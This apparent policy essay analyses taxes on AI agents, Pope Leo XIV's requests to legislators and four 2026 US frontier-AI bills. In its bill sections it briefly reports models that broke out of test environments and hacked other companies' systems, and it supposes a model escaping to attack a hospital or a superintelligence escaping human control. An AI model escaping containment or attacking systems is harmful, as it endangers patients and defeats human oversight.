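Suppose a job costs $100 before tax if a person does it and $110 if software does it. With a 30% tax on labor and a 5% tax on software, the employer would pay $130 for the person and $115.50 for the software. The employer would choose the software, even though it uses more resources to produce the same result. Removing this distortion would make the economy more productive and save some jobs.

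*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, makes a version of this argument, describing the tax as a way to help cancel out the tax break for automating a job. A 3% tax would close only a small part of the 25-point gap. Even closing all of it would not save the freight clerks' jobs, because a 25% tax would raise the agent's cost to only about $4.13 per invoice. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the bias, since payroll taxes help pay for workers' pensions, which software does not need. Taxing labour and machines fairly therefore justifies a moderate tax on agents, or a cut in payroll tax, but not a tax high enough to keep every clerk employed.

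Another argument for a tax is the cost of moving people between jobs. Each clerk checks about 10,800 invoices in a working year of 1,800 hours, so at the lower AI price the company saves $51,300 a year for every clerk it replaces. If she quickly finds equally productive work, the country gains roughly that much. If she is unemployed for the year, the country has the same checked invoices as before but has used $13,500 worth of AI and supervision to get them. The company's saving then comes entirely from her lost wages and the taxes on them. A temporary tax could slow such replacements until more clerks had retired or found other jobs.

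According to the ADP data, companies have mainly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing workers in large numbers, which weakens that argument. The harm to a 23-year-old is a missed start in a profession, and a tax that protects existing clerks would help that person only if the company also kept recruiting.

Governments also need revenue, and income and payroll taxes will bring in less if fewer people earn wages. This is one reason Bill Gates has called for a tax on AI tokens and robots. In a statement Casar's office published with the bill, the computer scientist Serena Booth argues that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. She is too confident, because the bill taxes the use of AI rather than job losses. AI companies could earn large sums by helping nurses and engineers who keep their jobs, and would owe the tax on that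 revenue too.

### Lost output, definitions and relocation

In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI* reported that critics of Bernie Sanders's planned robot tax called such a system unnecessary and hard to create. These objections apply even more to a tax high enough to save jobs.

If the freight clerks could find other jobs at the same wage, a $4.75 tax would cost the country $51,300 a year in lost output for each clerk it kept checking invoices. The company's customers would pay for much of this through higher freight charges. Khanna has also proposed that self-driving trucks keep a human driver even as they become safer and more efficient. Such a rule resembles an unlimited tax on driverless trucks, since they would stay illegal however cheap they became, and its cost would grow as the technology improved.

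Lawmakers would also have to define an AI agent. If the definition depended on how little human direction a system needs, a company could avoid the tax by making an employee click "continue" after each step. Casar's bill closes that loophole by taxing models and tokens, but it also taxes AI that helps people work. In the ADP study, occupations where AI was used this way had flat or rising employment. At 2% or 3%, a tax meant to protect workers would slightly raise the price of some tools that help them.

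The bill treats open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, differently. The company that runs one pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. That use would be fairly easy to show after 50 dismissals. It would be much harder to show at a firm that simply hired fewer graduates, and reduced hiring is the pattern in the payroll data. A new company that had never employed clerks would have no earlier workforce for comparison.

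Relocation is a serious problem for taxes on data centres, because a model running in another country can still check an Ohio company's invoices. Elizabeth Warren wants to base a tax on AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use, which would strengthen the incentive to build them abroad. A tax on AI services sold to American customers would be harder to escape, much as a shop cannot avoid sales tax by importing its goods. But the government would still have to collect it from foreign suppliers and detect private use of downloaded Chinese models. Khanna acknowledged part of this difficulty when he told the December hearing that America could not regulate and tax AI "if the best AI isn't American".

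### Wage subsidies, public jobs and shared ownership

A wage subsidy also makes workers cheaper compared with machines, without discouraging useful AI. It is best suited to reducing the harm to young workers. If the government paid 20% of a $45,000 salary for a graduate's first year, it would spend $9,000 and give the employer a reason to train someone. Some of the money would go to firms that would have hired the graduate anyway. A subsidy could not save the freight clerks' jobs after the price fall, because it would have to cover $51,300 of the $64,800 that each clerk costs per year.

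Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed a narrower incentive, a tax credit for 30% of the cost of training employees in AI, up to $2,500 per person each year. It would help people who already have jobs more than those who cannot get a first job. Senator Brian Schatz has planned a tax on AI companies' revenue that would pay for retraining, including living costs and health cover, and help state and local governments employ displaced workers, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026).

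Public jobs are the most direct answer to mass unemployment, and they fit Leo's view that work gives people more than an income. Khanna has proposed a federal programme called Work for America for young people, and Casar's bill would create jobs through grants. Paying for enough jobs would be difficult. A 3% tax on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $3 billion, enough for 40,000 full-time jobs with health cover if each costs $75,000 a year. A million such jobs would cost $75 billion a year, which would require either a much higher rate or, at 3%, AI revenue of $2.5 trillion. Casar's bill raises its rates as unemployment rises, but a programme for millions would probably need general taxation as well.

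Shared ownership would address the shift of income from workers to owners. Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in shares, that would make Americans part owners of the companies. The findings in his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* justify the tax by describing AI as a public resource that gets its value from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI agrees that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Unlike a tax on agents, a shareholding does not discourage a freight company from using AI, and its value grows if AI companies become more profitable. Taking half of existing companies could still deter investors from funding new ones, and the public would share the losses if share prices fell.

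A fund that owned only AI developers might also miss much of the gain from AI. When the price of checking an invoice falls from $2.50 to 25 cents, the AI supplier earns less per invoice, and the freight company or its customers keep the difference. If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gains could go to the owners of ordinary businesses that use it. A public fund with shares across the whole stock market, or a higher tax on profits in general, would capture more of those gains.

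## What the Pope asked of legislators and what they have done since

On 21 August, nine days after the House delegation attended the general audience, Leo received a different group, the International Catholic Legislators Network, and spoke to its members about AI. The speech was his fullest published advice to lawmakers that month.

The network dates from 2010. It offers Christians in public office religious formation, teaching by experts and contact with colleagues abroad, as Arocho Esteves (2026) explains in *AI must serve common good, not dominate humanity, pope tells lawmakers*. Its seventeenth annual meeting ran in Rome from 20 to 23 August, on the theme "Human Dignity and Artificial Intelligence". Members join as individuals, so their decisions at the meeting do not bind any parliament.

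No member of the US Congress is publicly known to have attended in 2026, and no list of participants has been found. The year before, on 23 August 2025, Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, joined an international group of Catholic lawmakers at a private audience, according to PoliticsNY's *Rep. Tom Suozzi meets with Pope Leo XIV at Vatican*. An American may well have attended in 2026 too, but there is no sign that Khanna, Newhouse or Krishnamoorthi did.

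### The requests of 21 August

Leo XIV told the legislators that their task was to guide innovation wisely, not to hinder it. He then asked them for laws and policies of several kinds:

- Protection from exploitation. A companion chatbot designed to keep a lonely teenager talking past midnight would be an obvious target.
- Personal privacy.
- Transparency about how people and institutions use new technologies.
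- Independent oversight at local, national and international level. It should include open discussion of the ethics behind AI systems, so that no single ideology or interest dictates their values.
- Vigilance about poorer nations' growing dependence on richer ones, which he fears could become a form of colonialism.
- Support for marriage, families and parents. He objected to AI that reduces relationships to data and simulations, and also to economic models that leave families insecure.

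The Pope also wanted AI to strengthen democratic institutions, and he complained about digital platforms that shape public debate without being accountable for it.

Most of what Leo asked for repeats *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he cited point by point, but he chose its milder parts. He repeated the request in no. 107 for open discussion of ethics but left out its request for politics capable of slowing things down. He did not mention autonomous weapons. He gave workers half a sentence, about employers who put the optimisation of systems before workers' dignity, and said nothing about retraining or taxes. A legislator who heard the speech but had not read the encyclical would think that Leo wanted only consumer protection, an independent regulator and help for parents.

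The Pope devoted his longest passage to the family, which suited a Catholic audience. It was also the subject on which American legislators had already written the most bills.

### Gates's endorsement

Bill Gates published a long essay on the risks of AI five days after the speech. He wrote that the encyclical had fascinated him and that he thought religious leaders could help with the questions AI raises because they spend their lives thinking about what it means to be human. McLellan treats the essay and Khanna's letters to the companies as evidence of the encyclical's lasting influence. The president of Mexico, Claudia Sheinbaum, had read two paragraphs of the encyclical aloud at a press conference, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was planning to take it on his summer holiday.

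Gates does not seem to share Leo's view of the technology. He wanted religious leaders to help answer, among other questions, how people can preserve their humanity when machines can "out-think us". That is hard to reconcile with no. 99, where Leo describes AI as mere imitation. Gates's support therefore suggests that readers can accept the Pope's concern about human purpose without accepting no. 99. His support has some influence in the technology industry, but he gave up nothing by offering it and has no vote in Congress.

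### The bishops' task force

On 16 September the governing committee of the US bishops' conference met representatives of technology firms and AI specialists at its headquarters in Washington. The same day, the conference announced a task force on AI and human dignity, as Christian (2026) reported in *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*. Its chair, Oscar Cantú, is the bishop of San Jose, whose diocese includes Silicon Valley and much of Khanna's district. He said the Pope had given the Church "marching orders" and that the task force's goal was to carry out the vision in *Magnifica Humanitas*. The conference had not yet chosen the other members.

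The task force's subjects are human dignity, religious liberty, democratic institutions, workers, families and vulnerable people. Religious liberty is an old concern of the American bishops and was not among Leo's requests in August. His requests did include poorer nations, which are not on the task force's list.

More than a dozen bishops also visited members of Congress that day. They asked for AI safety rules and for the Kids Online Safety Act, which their staff had been backing since before the summer. Archbishop Alexander Sample of Portland, Oregon, said they took advantage of already being in Washington (Scanlon, 2026, *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act*).

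The visit was badly timed, as members were about to leave Washington until after the November elections. Saxena (2026) reported the next day in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Some Republicans agreed with Trump that companies should regulate themselves, while some Democrats wanted legislation.

The task force is the best-documented effect of the encyclical in the United States, because its chair cites the encyclical as the reason for creating it. But bishops are expected to act on a pope's teaching. Their response shows that Leo can get the American Church to work on AI, not whether the Church can influence Congress.

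### The Pope and the White House in the autumn

On 28 September, on the flight home from a visit to France, a journalist asked Leo whether he worried that AI could be catastrophic. He said he was not losing sleep over fears of an apocalypse, but that people should take safety concerns seriously, according to Scanlon (2026) in *Washington Letter*. His answer added a little to an encyclical that several critics had faulted for ignoring the danger. That week he also sought an "alliance" with artists and cultural institutions against attempts to use AI to remove humanity from art, as Nerozzi (2026) reported in *Vatican renewing alliance with 'artists and cultural institutions' against AI*. He made no new request to legislators in either remark.

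The day after the flight, Trump met technology executives at the White House and announced that they had agreed to voluntary safety standards, including checks by independent auditors. He compared the agreement to a constitution. He also ordered federal agencies to call AI "superintelligence". He told Time in an interview published on 1 October that he was "not going to kill a thing based on phony threats".

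The administration's policy was more cautious than Trump's language. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a Transformer article by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), reports that by early December a White House body called the SI Force had given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It adds that a law requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

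Auditors would meet part of Leo's request for independent oversight. But their independence is doubtful if the company they check selects and pays them, a familiar problem in financial auditing, and a company can leave a voluntary agreement when it becomes expensive. There is also no sign that the White House was responding to the Pope. It had a more pressing reason to show concern, since only 31% of American adults approved of Trump's handling of AI in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, and several Republican candidates had broken with him over data centres.

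### Four bills on advanced AI

Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and whether companies must meet a fixed standard.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version on 23 July with five co-sponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Larger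 developers, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Trahan has since published a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill.

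The fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes much further. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced it in September. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a hostile article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes its main provisions.

| Bill | What it would require | Closest request by the Pope | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
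| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation by independent organisations; government power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Transparency and independent oversight | Not law; no Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model, with testing by independent organisations | Independent oversight | Not law; announced on 3 December |
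| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies; binding safety standards; liability for harm to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Independent oversight, and the encyclical's call for politics able to slow things down (no. 107) | Discussion draft; one Republican sponsor |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed "precursor" traits; a pause in advanced development; a new federal department | The call to slow down, taken much further than Leo takes it | Not law; introduced in September |

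Suppose a company trains a model that can break into hospital computer networks, and its engineers plan to use the model themselves for six months before selling access. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would not need approval until the release, so the model could attack a hospital during those six months without having been approved. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before the engineers could use it. If it still escaped and forced a hospital to cancel operations, the company would be liable even though nobody had intended the attack. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an independent organisation would examine the model and the government could block it, but no binding federal standard would define how safe it had to be. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the company might not have been allowed to train the model.

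The SAFE AI Act fits Leo's advice best. Its government evaluators do not depend on the company for a fee, and its liability provisions apply his principle that a person must answer for what an AI system does. It is also the only one of the three Commerce Department bills that directly addresses the pace of development. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require the company to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect permit a ban on fully automated AI research.

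They consider delay the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, these measures would begin on 1 September 2028, more than two years after Leo published the encyclical.

The ban is harder to reconcile with the August speech, in which Leo told legislators not to hinder innovation. He wants governments to be able to slow AI down, but he has not asked them to outlaw a whole class of systems. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably escape human control could still derive a ban from his principles, but Leo himself has never made that claim.

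### Oversight at several levels

In August, Leo asked for oversight at the local, national and international levels. His request came closer than the encyclical had to addressing whether a national AI law should override state laws, a question that had divided Congress for more than a year.

The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards but limited its override of state laws to three functions. In mid-September Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

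The change fits Leo's principle of subsidiarity, since a state could add protections that its residents want. He might still accept some national standards, because Utah may not be able to test a frontier model on its own.

No American statute can supply international oversight. For that, the President would have to negotiate with other governments.

### Requests the bills leave out

None of the four is mainly a privacy law, and their published summaries contain nothing about opening a company's ethical framework to public dispute. A regulator could certify that a model will not help anyone attack a power grid and never examine whose values shape its answers about abortion or immigration. Many Americans would prefer that a government agency not examine those values, for the reasons David Sacks gave in May. Leo's request would be safer if companies had to publish their frameworks and outsiders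 debated them.

Poorer nations are also left out. A clinic in Ghana that uses an American model would benefit from American safety tests, but Ghana would have no say in what the tests covered. Its government would depend on a foreign regulator as well as a foreign company. Congress could help by paying for local computing capacity or training local staff, but no prominent AI bill of 2026 is known to do either.

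Legislators have gone further on families, in separate bills. One is the Kids Online Safety Act. Another is the SAFE KIDS Act, which Schiff and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced on 23 June. It would require chatbots to have protective design features and parental settings, and it responds to concern about children who rely on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026). Leo described the same danger in August when he spoke of simulated relationships. The bills do not address his complaint that economic insecurity weakens families, though the tax and public jobs that Khanna supports would.

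### Influence or coincidence?

No sponsor of the four bills is known to have cited the Pope, the encyclical or the August visit as a reason for them. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act gave their reasons in a joint announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Beyer mentioned recent incidents and expert warnings. Maloy said companies should have to show they had done their homework. In July, Obernolte wanted to protect Americans from catastrophic risk while keeping the country ahead in AI. His ally Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted to avoid fifty different sets of state rules, according to Office of Rep. Obernolte.

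Silence is weak evidence by itself, because a legislator may find an encyclical persuasive and still prefer to quote engineers. But sponsors sometimes name an outside prompt. The backers of another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, said it "responds directly" to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. The employees had asked the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Since legislators were willing to credit AI workers, and many had praised a popular American pope, one might expect at least one sponsor to credit Leo if he had prompted a bill.

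The bills' contents also give little evidence that Leo inspired them. Many sources called for independent testing and government oversight in 2026, so a bill could include either without drawing on his requests. His less common requests, especially those on poorer nations and on opening companies' values to dispute, would be better evidence of his influence, but the bills leave them out.

The SAFE AI Act more closely matches the requests of a secular coalition of advocacy groups, which wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, the day the bishops visited Congress. The groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluation, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The bill has a version of all three measures. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In the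 letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts. Even this match does not prove that the letter shaped the bill, since the sponsors may already have been drafting it.

The timing also makes it less likely that the Pope influenced the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, Trahan and Obernolte reworked an earlier draft during seven weeks of consultation. That draft must therefore have existed by about the beginning of June, roughly a week after the encyclical appeared, and congressional staff are unlikely to have written a national framework for AI in that time.

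The case that the Pope influenced legislators is stronger on issues where Catholics lobbied directly. Catholic policy staff told the National Catholic Register in June that the encyclical was shaping conversations about AI in Congress, and bishops followed up in person. If the Kids Online Safety Act passes in 2027, Catholic staff and bishops can fairly claim some credit, although the bill is older than the encyclical. Elham Tabassi predicted that Leo would affect the discussion more than the statutes, and so far that seems right.

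Khanna is the clearest example of a legislator using the encyclical. He cited it to eight companies within a day of the general audience. But he is not a lead sponsor of any of the four bills, and the tax bill he joined on 20 August was already before the House when he went to Rome. The visit may have made him keener on the tax bill, but there is no evidence either way.

### After the midterm elections

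On 3 November the Democrats won back both the House and the Senate. The sponsors of the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which begins in January 2027. Trump will still be president and could veto legislation, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act will therefore matter more if it helps to attract other Republicans.

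Newhouse, the only Republican known to have made the August trip, is retiring, which makes it harder to present Khanna's use of the encyclical as bipartisan.

Khanna's party will control the House. The Select Committee on China is temporary, so the new House must decide whether to renew it. If it does, and Khanna remains the committee's senior Democrat, he will be the obvious candidate to replace John Moolenaar as chair. He could then call hearings and, if the House gives the committee subpoena power, compel the kind of answers the eight companies never publicly gave him. The committee's remit would clearly cover questions to OpenAI about Chinese firms copying its models, but he would have to persuade another committee to ask about matters outside it, such as whether a bank lets a machine refuse loans.

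On 30 October, 91 members of Congress from both parties asked Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to invite Leo to address a joint session in January, as Christian (2026) reported in *Over 90 US lawmakers call for Pope Leo to address next Congress*. They hoped an American-born pope would be a unifying force after a divisive election, and wrote of service, compassion and human dignity. None of the reasons Christian quotes mentions AI.

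The letter's two organisers may no longer be in Congress if Leo speaks there. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, lost his seat, and Mike Thompson, a California Democrat, was projected to lose his. Johnson reportedly plans to step aside as Speaker. Jeffries, who also received the request, is running for the post and could soon be able to grant it. Francis, the first pope to address a joint session, used his 2015 speech to call for the abolition of the death penalty. The federal government resumed executions five years later.
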